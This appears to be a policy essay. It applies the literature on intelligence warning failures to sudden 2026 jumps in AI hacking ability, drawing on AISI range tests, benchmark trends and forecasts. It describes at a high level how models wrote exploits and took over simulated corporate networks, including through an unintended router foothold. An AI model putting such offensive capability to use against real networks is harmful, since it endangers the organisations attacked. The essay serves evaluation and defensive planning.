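# Anticipating sudden jumps in AI hacking ability: lessons from intelligence warning failures

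## What can the study of surprise attacks say about AI hacking ability?

Strategic warning is notice of a possible serious threat, given early enough for decision makers to prepare. Governments have employed specialists in it since the late 1940s. For about sixty years, scholars have studied why it fails, and why Pearl Harbor and many later attacks surprised governments that already had evidence of them. AI now poses a similar problem. AI models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can now break into computer networks, and in 2026 that ability improved faster than the earlier trend. In December, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

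The older research on surprise attacks is largely about general staffs, but no general staff plans a sudden jump in AI hacking ability. How much of the research applies to AI depends on what people failed to see in each case and at what stage the warning failed.

### How warning works

Cynthia Grabo spent thirty years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense. According to her book *Warning Intelligence* (1987), warning became its own specialty during the crises of the late 1940s, especially the Berlin blockade. Small groups of analysts, she writes, began to list the activities that might precede an attack by a foreign state. Each entry on such a list is an indicator, which is something observable, chosen in advance, whose change makes the feared event more or less likely.

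Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, describes warning as a chain of steps, drawn up by the scholar Thomas Mahnken. An enemy does something, and the intelligence service either observes it or misses it. Analysts interpret what the service collects and must separate signals (evidence that points to the coming event) from noise (irrelevant or misleading evidence). They present their reading to decision makers, who may do the right thing, the wrong thing or nothing. Grabo adds that a warning is useless if the analyst never passes it on or if it fails to convince the minister who receives it. The full sequence is therefore to collect, assess, warn, persuade and respond, and the response lies with someone outside the warning service.

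In *The Warning Renaissance*, a study for the US National Intelligence University, Proctor (2024) found no settled answer on how far analysts are obliged to persuade decision makers. Most writers count a warning as successful only if it is convincing enough to make action possible. Henry Kissinger reputedly told his analysts, "You warned me, but you didn't convince me." Yet Western services also hold that intelligence officers should not recommend policy, and an analyst who pushes hard for action comes close to doing that. Part of the outcome is also outside the analyst's control, because it depends on receptivity, the readiness of decision makers to believe a warning and act on it.

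According to Copple, for example, American and British intelligence services warned their governments three months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Large numbers of Russian troops then moved towards the border, and on 19 February, days before the first bombardment, field hospitals were going up nearby. The invasion still surprised France and Germany, whose leaders had refused to believe that Vladimir Putin was serious.

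A warning three months before an attack is useful in different ways from a warning days before. Grabo calls a warning strategic if it leaves decision makers time for countermeasures, and tactical if the attack has begun or is so close that nobody can call the forces back. Davis (2003), a CIA specialist in analytic method, instead distinguishes the two by content, using "tactical" for warning of a specific incident, with its perpetrator, target and timing, and "strategic" for warning of a change in the general level or character of a danger. Gentry and Gordon's *Strategic Warning Intelligence* describes strategic warning as long-range analysis that alerts senior leaders to threats and opportunities, and they elsewhere put its horizon at six months to two years. Proctor thinks the two terms have caused so much confusion that the profession should stop using them.

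The time-based definition seems more useful for AI, though this is an inference, since all these authors had states and terrorists in mind. A warning that models able to take over an ordinary company network will be cheap within a year would be strategic, while a warning that a particular gang is using one against a particular hospital tonight would be tactical. Davis explains that strategic warning is worth having even though it is vaguer. A householder who cannot know which night a burglar will come can still fit lights, better locks and an alarm, which help on any night. On this view, the purpose of warning is to limit damage, and accurate prediction is only one way to do that.

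The public usually calls a surprise an "intelligence failure". In *What We Mean When We Call Something an Intelligence Failure*, Gomez (2025) finds no agreed definition of the term. In 1990 American analysts correctly estimated that Yugoslavia would break up amid ethnic violence. The estimate had no apparent effect on policy, and policymakers seemed surprised when the violence began. Davis interprets the public record on the attacks of 11 September 2001 similarly: intelligence officers gave strategic warning and officials believed it, but the government did not take protective measures to match. It is natural to call faults in collection, assessment or communication intelligence failures, and to call faults in the response policy failures.

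Richard Betts, a political scientist, doubts that failures of analysis can be separated from failures of decision, because analysis and decision constantly influence each other and leaders often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. The broader term "warning failure" avoids assigning blame in advance. It means a surprise that occurs because people did not warn of the event, did not pass the warning on, did not believe it or did not act on it.

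### From a software flaw to a network

Hacking also involves a chain of steps, from finding a flaw to using it. Suppose a company runs a web page where customers type their names. The program behind the page sets aside memory for 64 characters but never checks the length, so a longer entry overwrites the neighbouring memory. This flaw is a vulnerability, and by itself it may only crash the program. An attacker who finds an entry that makes the server run the attacker's own commands has an exploit, a working method of using the flaw. A flaw that the program's maker does not yet know about is a zero-day, and customers have no fix to install for it.

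The attacker now controls one machine. That machine may hold a password that an administrator left behind, and the password may also work on a second machine. From there the attacker looks for the server that manages everybody's accounts, because controlling that server more or less means controlling the network.

Testers measure parts of this chain separately. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used ExploitBench, a test that gives a model a vulnerability and measures whether it can build a complete exploit. In a capture-the-flag task, a self-contained hacking puzzle, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to reach a hidden string of text, the flag.

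A model could be good at such puzzles and still be unable to combine the skills over many hours. Testers check this with a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must carry out a many-step attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a range called The Last Ones. Its 32 steps go from the first reconnaissance of a corporate network to complete takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish them. The range has no active defenders and doesn't penalize a model for actions that would set off alarms, so AISI treats success on it as evidence only about small, weakly defended networks.

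In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish that range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December, two OpenAI models had solved a harder range in every completed run. The harder range had stronger security and no deliberately planted route.

### Jumps, and what exactly surprises people

A jump is a measured result clearly above the extrapolated earlier trend. The most telling unit for it is months. Take the time horizon, the length of task, in expert human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Suppose the best models' time horizon has been doubling every *d* months, and a new model reaches *r* times the value that the trend gave for its date. The new model is then

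*d* × log₂ *r*

months ahead of the trend. If the doubling time is six months, a result four times the expected value is a jump of twelve months. If the doubling time is three months, the same result is a jump of six. The size of a jump thus depends on the trend line that someone has drawn through the earlier results, and with few or noisy results ordinary scatter can look like a jump.

A jump in AI hacking ability may not surprise everyone. Engineers who have tested a model for weeks before its release know roughly how it will score, while a hospital's IT manager who has never seen the trend may be astonished by a result that falls exactly on it. Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer argue in *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy* that any review of a surprise should establish who was surprised, in what way and when, and this applies to AI hacking too.

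For the "in what way", the most direct help comes from a paper by two scholars at the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, count a technological development as a strategic surprise if it unexpectedly overturns core planning assumptions, changes a strategic domain and so calls for a major response. They then sort such surprises along a technology's life:

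- A revolutionary discovery emerges. Cold fusion would have been one, had it worked.
- An expected technology arrives at an unexpected time.
- People find a new use for something familiar, as soldiers in Ukraine did with hobby drones.
- A technology spreads faster than norms and standards can follow.
- Side effects appear much later, as with asbestos.
- Several technologies combine, as the internet did with personal computers and smartphones.

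Langan Riekhof and Lin concede that, under the definition, policymakers partly decide whether a surprise counts as strategic, because it depends on how they react. This is a problem because a development that leaders wrongly ignore might not qualify, even though warning has failed in that case. It is safer to classify a development by the response it warranted, regardless of how leaders reacted.

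Three of these surprises matter most for hacking ability: that a capability exists, when it arrives and who obtains it.

The deepest surprise is discovering that a capability exists at all. *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"* (Bar, 2025), by a former Israeli intelligence officer, calls a surprise "fundamental" if the victim had never considered the event possible, and "situational" if the threat was familiar and only its circumstances or timing seemed improbable. Japan's leaders knew of the technology behind the atomic bomb but thought a bomb infeasible, so Hiroshima was a fundamental surprise to them. AI hacking as a whole would no longer be a fundamental surprise, because AISI has tested models for it since 2023, but a particular hacking skill that no tester has thought to look for still could be.

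A jump almost by definition surprises people by its timing, since the trend already pointed to the same result at a later date. The standard example is the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949. American officials expected a Soviet bomb, but not that soon. Langan Riekhof and Lin say that the test came at least five years earlier than American estimates had anticipated. Arnold, in *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy*, reports that the estimates gave mid-1953 as the most likely date, which makes the error about four years.

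Langan Riekhof and Lin point out that a rival's acquisition of a capability can be a strategic surprise even if one's own country had it first. They cite the Chinese AI model DeepSeek, which shocked Washington in 2025. The most obvious way for a rival to gain hacking ability is through an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tests as the leading closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

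If a lag of about four to seven months persists, a jump in a closed model is a strategic warning to everybody else that people whom no company has vetted will probably have something similar within months. This inference rests on a past average, and imitators could take longer to match a large jump. The theft of a closed model would remove the lag altogether. The lag is also uncomfortably short, since most of that range falls below the six months to two years that Gentry and Gordon regard as the horizon of strategic warning.

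### Where an attack and a technology differ

In the classic cases, the attacker tried to hide its plans from the victim. Some scholars have reserved the term "strategic surprise" for such cases, which would exclude a jump in AI ability. Arnold objects that the consequences are what matter to the victim. The Iranian revolutionaries of 1979 surprised Washington only as a by-product of deposing the Shah, but American strategy in the Persian Gulf still collapsed. Ariel Levite's definition, quoted in INSS's *Strategic Surprise*, does not require a plotter either, only that an actor suddenly realises it has been working from a mistaken picture of the threats it faces. A jump in AI ability could count as a strategic surprise on either view.

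Warning work is still different when nobody is plotting the surprise. Analysts conventionally treat a threat as capability combined with hostile intent. Proctor notes that Grabo focused more on intent, having concluded that warning fails more often from a lack of political insight than from a lack of military evidence. Techniques for inferring an adversary's intentions or recognizing a feint are of little use in predicting how good the next model will be, but they can help predict what a criminal group or foreign intelligence service will do with it.

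Another difference is that somebody knows a secret war plan, whereas even a model's developer may not know what the model can do. When AISI tested Mythos Preview on its ranges, it let the model read and write up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. Performance was still improving at that limit, so even the people testing the model had not found the most it could do.

Scholars of surprise attacks know a milder form of this difficulty. Arnold observes that the Japanese General Staff resisted the Pearl Harbor plan until October 1941, so before then no American could have known that Japan would carry it out. Once Japan had decided, however, a spy could have discovered the decision. If nobody has yet drawn a skill out of a model, there is no record of that skill for a spy to find.

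Testers, however, have a large advantage over intelligence analysts because they can measure a model's ability directly, in advance, and as often as their budgets allow. American analysts could not run trials to see how often the Japanese fleet would reach Hawaii. The advantage has limits. AISI also tested Mythos Preview on a range that simulates industrial control systems, and the model failed to complete it. But the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test gave little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. Testers also need access to the model. If a developer, at home or abroad, withholds it, the government has to rely on fragmentary evidence from outside, like the analysts described in the warning literature.

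Finally, an attack begins at a definite moment, such as when an army crosses a border, whereas AI progress is continuous and partly public. Companies release one model after another, and testers publish scores. Langan Riekhof and Lin think that papers, patents and commercial activity give ample early notice of most new technologies, and that the hard part is picking out the developments that matter. A public record also gives analysts something Grabo's generation rarely had, a numerical trend against which to measure a departure. But the record doesn't show a clear point at which the danger begins. A model that completes 22 of 32 steps is followed by one that completes a few more, so somebody has to decide beforehand which score should set off a warning.

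## Were the jumps of 2026 real, and did anyone forecast them?

Two sets of test results in 2026 looked like jumps: Claude Mythos Preview's in April, and those of two OpenAI models on AISI's harder range in December. Some forecasters had made numerical predictions, and several research groups had drawn trend lines. Comparing these predictions and trends with the outcomes gives different answers for finding software flaws, exploiting them and attacking whole networks.

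### What forecasters expected

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to predict the best scores AI models would reach on five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, later worked with the organisers to analyse the 421 replies. The respondents expected rapid progress, and half thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They were also fairly junior. Of the 73% with some professional or academic experience of AI, four in five had five years or less.

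One of the five benchmarks, Cybench, is a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from professional hacking competitions.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Professional hacking puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
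| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

OpenAI's o3 model soon raised two of the starting scores, to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath, which made those two forecasts easier than they look. The median forecasts for mathematics and machine-learning research were almost exactly right, and the one for software repair was too high. The Cybench forecast was 20 points too low, the largest miss of the five. If Cybench scores rose steadily through the year, they passed the median forecast of 62% in about July, which would put the median forecaster roughly five months behind.

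Only a few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts, and Epoch AI used their explanations to guess at two reasons the forecasts missed. Some respondents did not extend the existing trend and only remarked that the benchmark looked hard. Others expected AI companies to keep quiet about high scores, since a model that does well at hacking puzzles invites scrutiny. This second group may have judged the models' ability correctly but misjudged what companies would publish. Respondents did better on OpenAI's rating of its models' cyber risk, giving a 60% chance that the company would raise it from low to medium during 2025, which it did.

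The survey is therefore modest evidence that even people who expected fast progress in AI underestimated progress in hacking in particular. But it covers only one hacking benchmark in one year, and its forecasts stopped at December 2025. The closest thing to a numerical forecast of the April and December 2026 results is a trend line.

### How AISI draws its trend line

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the most fully explained trend line, which tracks the time horizons of the best models.

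AISI starts with its "narrow cyber suite", self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a target. Some require reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), and others require attacking websites. AISI defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs to complete it. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs each model on the tasks and uses the model's success rates to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, the estimate was 16 minutes.

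Finally, AISI takes the best models at each date and fits an exponential curve to their horizons:

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Here *H*₀ is the horizon at the start, *t* is the number of months since then and *d* is the doubling time. AISI describes the curve as an imperfect model of past results, not a prediction. But to tell whether a new result is a jump, one has to extend the curve.

AISI also caps each model at 2.5 million tokens per task. This is low (AISI allows 100 million on its ranges), so the results understate what the models can do. But the cap keeps old and new results comparable, and without it recent models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

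In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. Over a year, the horizon grows 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. So two months before Mythos Preview, AISI had already concluded that progress was about twice as fast as it had thought in November. A planner still using the November estimate would have been surprised by models that exactly matched the February trend.

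Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both of which AISI tested in April, were well above even the February line. The size of the gap is hard to estimate because both models solved nearly every task, so the results give a lower bound on their horizons but no useful upper bound. The suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time within the token cap. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed the cap. AISI also has few human timings for those six tasks, so their true lengths are uncertain.

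The earlier trend looks fairly solid. The doubling time before Mythos Preview stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. AISI did not know whether the two new models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend, and two models released within weeks of each other could not have shown which.

### Other trend lines, and a warning about comparing them

Other researchers had found similar rates of progress. In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) combined five hacking benchmarks, with tasks that take experts from half a second to 25 hours. The length of the tasks that models could complete half the time was doubling about every five months, and had reached six minutes for the best models of mid-2025.

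A larger study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, used 291 tasks and enlisted ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. For comparison, AISI used figures from METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, to calculate that horizons on software engineering tasks have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024.

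These groups used different tasks and success rates, but their results for the period since 2024 all fall between about four and six months. This agreement makes it less likely that AISI drew its February line too low and so made ordinary progress look like a jump.

The groups agree much less on the length of the horizon. Extending Peters's line from June 2025 to February 2026 gives a horizon of about 18 minutes. Lyptus estimated about three hours, at the same 50% success rate, for the best models of early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. Taken at face value, that is ten times longer than expected, or nearly 17 months ahead of trend, which would be a far bigger jump than anyone has claimed for Mythos Preview. Much of the gap probably comes from the change of test. The two studies used different tasks, and *extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) lists its single-shot evaluations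 as a limitation. A jump is only credible if the trend and the new result come from the same test, run in the same way.

Token budgets can distort the comparison just as badly. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, the same model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals ten months of progress. AISI uses a fixed token cap, so its own trend line avoids this error.

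The departure from trend may also have begun before April. 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*, a second-hand summary of the Lyptus study, places Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex above both of Lyptus's trend lines. If the summary is right, these early-2026 models had opened a gap some weeks before Mythos Preview widened it.

### Seven months ahead, or three, or thirteen

AISI's suite could show that Mythos Preview was above the trend, but estimating how far above required harder tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index, the Cyber-ECI, and compares new models with the straight line that earlier models have followed since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

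Neither interval includes zero, so on this index both models were probably above trend. The width of the first interval matters for planning. A three-month lead would be a modest acceleration, but a thirteen-month lead would be about as long as the whole period Epoch AI used to fit the trend line. Much of the improvement also comes from a few tests: two new exploit-writing benchmarks, AISI's ranges and a set of attacks on cryptocurrency programs that Anthropic itself designed.

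The index also helps explain a public argument. Some commentators had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests and that no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's release. Epoch AI found that people were talking about two versions of Mythos Preview. An early checkpoint, a version saved during training, was close to GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave to selected organisations on 7 April was much stronger. Several of the benchmarks in the first comparisons were also close to saturation, so they could hardly have distinguished GPT-5.5 from Mythos Preview.

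### The case that there was no jump

In June 2026, Meserole told the US Congress that nothing sudden had happened (*The AI Security Landscape*, 2026). He testified as executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, and gave two kinds of evidence.

In early 2025, a team of AI security researchers predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from roughly 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored about 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos Preview later scored 93%, which Meserole considers only slightly above the projection.

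This is weak evidence about hacking. SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can repair software, and a model could improve faster at attacking than at repairing. Scores were also close to the benchmark's ceiling. According to analyses cited by Epoch AI, 5 to 10% of the questions are faulty, so 93% is about as high as a model can legitimately score, which left no room for a large jump. Even so, the share of tasks that the best model failed fell from about 20% to 7% within months. The forecast was first too high and then too low, which doesn't suggest smooth progress.

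Meserole's other evidence was a history of AI systems finding real flaws. In 2024 an AI-based system in a US government competition found one in SQLite, a widely used database program. In 2025 researchers at Berkeley found 15 zero-days using the models then available, and Google's Big Sleep system found about 20. This is better evidence, but it covers only finding flaws. The testimony gives no trend for exploiting them, the skill in which Epoch AI measured the largest departure from trend.

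Companies have reasons both to play down jumps and to play them up. An industry body facing legislators may prefer its members' products to look predictable, while Anthropic, which announced Mythos Preview as a "leap", benefits if customers believe it was one.

Meserole's claim that policymakers should have seen such models coming is better supported. On Epoch AI's central estimate, an official who had extended the earlier trend would have expected a model as strong as Mythos Preview in about November 2026, and would have been surprised by when it arrived. Officials who had never looked at the trend would have been surprised that such a model could exist at all, even if there had been no jump.

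### Finding flaws

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. The most dramatic evidence on finding flaws is Epoch AI's count of the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations published, which was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

But Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. If organisations suddenly spend far more on looking for flaws, they will find more, even with a model no better than the last one. Establishing a jump in ability would require testing old and new models on the same code with the same budget. At the time of Epoch AI's analysis, no unsaturated public benchmark did this for finding flaws in source code.

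The start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's ability. This suggests that older models were already good at understanding such flaws, and makes it harder to argue that only Mythos Preview could. But recognising a flaw may be much easier than locating it in millions of lines of code, so AISLE's result doesn't prove that a small model could have found the flaws itself.

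Curl, a code library for transferring data, is among the most heavily audited in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners over it before they received results from Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the new model found more, or more advanced, problems than the earlier tools. The test was severe because the earlier tools had already caught the flaws that were easiest to find, but a very large advance in ability might still have been expected to produce better results.

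Organisations whose code had been searched less thoroughly were more enthusiastic. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, though the model found no new classes of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that the newest models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attacks on one's own systems) in under three weeks. These reports describe how useful the models were but don't compare them with older models, so they can't show whether there was a jump.

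The sceptics therefore have the better case on finding flaws. Models had been improving at it for about two years, and spending can largely explain the surge in spring 2026. But Epoch AI credits Mythos Preview with judging the severity of flaws better and raising fewer false alarms. That saves a great deal of human checking, so it may have changed what defenders and attackers could do in practice even if the model was not much better at finding flaws.

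### Exploiting flaws

Three months before Mythos Preview, the security researcher Heelan (2026) predicted roughly what was coming. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes an experiment in which two models built over 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios. GPT-5.2 succeeded in every scenario and Claude Opus 4.5 in all but two. Heelan concluded that people should prepare for a near future in which a state's or gang's ability to write exploits and break into networks depends on how many tokens it can process rather than how many hackers it employs.

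Heelan gave no date or probability, so the prediction cannot be scored like the survey. It does show that someone working closely with January's models could see the direction of progress, that those models could already write exploits, and that Mythos Preview improved an existing skill.

The improvement was large on tests with room left to measure it. ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in V8, a program that runs the code in web pages, and awards points for how far a model gets through 16 steps, the last of which is running the attacker's own commands. ExploitGym uses 898 real flaws in V8, the Linux operating system and other programs, and gives credit only for complete success. Both are among the tests that put Mythos Preview ahead of the trend. In Anthropic's own analyses, Mythos Preview often wrote exploits that ran arbitrary commands, which earlier models could rarely do.

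Capture-the-flag tasks, which usually require a model both to find a weakness and to use it, fit this pattern. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level puzzles. A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that people without any cyber expertise can now solve all of the harder puzzles in its study with an AI agent, a model that acts on a computer by itself. Those puzzles had been very difficult for people using the chatbots of August 2025, even with eight hours to work on them. Because this comparison combines better models with a better way of using them, it is stronger evidence of wider access than of the size of any jump.

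By the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra later in 2026, ExploitBench was no longer informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100%. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post that relays OpenAI's figures, the score fell to 39% on a version of the benchmark rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the older ones may have been in the model's training data. Either way, the perfect score overstates how reliably the model can exploit an unfamiliar flaw.

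The same post reports that Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70% of its flaws can be exploited in the required way. If OpenAI ran the test under the same conditions, Astra exploited about two-thirds of the flaws that could be exploited that way.

The evidence of a jump in April 2026 is strongest for exploiting flaws. Several benchmarks that were not yet saturated show it, and Epoch AI's index, which mostly measures this skill, puts its size at about seven months. The evidence of a further jump with GPT-6 Astra is weaker because the score on one of the main tests reached 100%, so that test can't measure how many months the jump represents.

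### Attacking whole networks

The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never finished. The difference in average steps completed was less stark, at 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6. The change looks abrupt when measured by finished attacks, but more like a large gain in an ability that was already improving when measured by steps.

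AISI then received a newer checkpoint of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first to finish Cooling Tower, the industrial range where the earlier version had got stuck, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 and the earlier Mythos Preview each finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10, which fits Epoch AI's explanation of why some people thought those two models were equal. With only ten attempts each, two equally good versions would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time by luck alone. The evidence that the newer version is better therefore comes from both ranges together and its other test results.

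Booz Allen, an American consultancy, set 18 AI models to break into a live network, and only Mythos finished (Constantin 2026, *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*). When the firm added a cheap harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools and keeps it on task, the gap closed. So other models with better support could do some of what had seemed unique to Mythos. The April jump in network attacks was real for models using simple tools, but the jump in what a determined attacker could have done with any good model was probably smaller.

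The evidence changed again in December. AISI had spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the range's purpose as testing whether a model can find and exploit a path into a network where nobody has planted one. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the NCSC helped review its security design.

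*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The network has separate systems of Windows accounts for ordinary business, network management and research. Administrators must use a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software on the machines looks for attacks. The model starts on a computer connected to the network, without a valid account. It must gain control of the research systems by recovering the hash (a scrambled form) of the chief administrator's password. AISI gave the models this objective and no further guidance.

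GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

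The models also worked in a way AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on knowledge of cryptography and operating system internals.

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the people who built the range had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". They knew the range and the models as well as anyone outside the companies, and their loose forecast was wrong. But de Zoete gave no date, and Zero Energy was new, so it had no earlier trend to extend. By the strict definition, nobody can say how many months ahead of trend the Astra models were.

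The range was also easier than a well-run real network in several ways:

- AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off, so the results do not describe what an ordinary user could get them to do.
- No human or AI defenders were watching for the attack or responding to it.
- AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections that includes Credential Guard, which shields stored login secrets, because it worked badly in the simulation.
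- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now use.

A misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. In effect, this gave them an internal foothold that AISI had not intended. The runs are therefore better evidence about what a model can do once inside a network than about whether it can get in.

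These weaknesses matter a great deal to whether the Astra models could take over a real company, but much less to whether ability had jumped, because GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same range and still failed every time. The comparison doesn't show how close Sol came. An all-or-nothing score would be the same for a model that failed at the last obstacle as for one that failed at the first.

A model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's own safety policy if, for instance, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when told only the desired goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High", but rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical". AISI considers that its own results support the "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

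The security firm Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average scores of 100% in simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. But the firm saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Targets described as "hardened" evidently vary widely in how well they are protected, and Zero Energy, which had no defenders and lacked some protections, was not among the most hardened.

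In tests on whole networks, the April results support a moderate jump against weakly defended targets, though other models could have made part of that jump with better supporting software. The later results support a larger change, from a model that always failed on a well-configured network to two that always succeeded. The network's builders did not foresee this change, though how many months of progress it represents is unknown. It is also uncertain how far the change extends to networks that people are actively defending. Irregular's tests of evasion, which an attacker needs when someone is watching, give some reason for doubt, as GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%.

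## Why can steady progress produce a sudden jump?

An attack on a network succeeds only if many steps succeed in sequence, so a small improvement at each step can make a large difference to the outcome. This probably explains part of what happened in 2026. Larger token budgets, continued training, tests that have become too easy and delays before release can also produce jumps. Jumps from some of these causes are foreseeable well in advance, at least to people with the right data.

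### Long chains

Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like the one in AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, and a model completes each step with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then completes the whole attack with probability *p*³², which is about 3% if *p* is 0.90, 19% if *p* is 0.95 and 52% if *p* is 0.98. Someone tracking single steps would see the success rate rise from 90% to 98% while the rate of finished attacks rose about fifteenfold.

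Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the longest chain, *H*, that a model completes with success rate *s*:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

A model that completes each step with probability *p* = 0.98 has an even chance of completing about 34 steps in a row, and raising *p* to 0.99 increases that to 69. Halving the failure rate roughly doubles the number of steps. If long tasks are chains of such steps, an exponential trend in time horizons only requires the failure rate per step to keep halving. Each halving adds less to accuracy than the one before, so progress will seem to be slowing on tests of single steps.

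Sinha and colleagues tested whether a task's length alone can make a model fail. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each and asked them to keep a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models got the first step right almost every time, but when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model's accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go, and the next best model managed 432.

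The same pattern appears in hacking tests. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's average success rate on short network-attack tasks was only six percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's. On CyScenarioBench, the firm's set of long attack scenarios, the average rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. If the chain formula holds, the failure rate per step fell by about 60%, however many steps the scenarios have.

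### Retries

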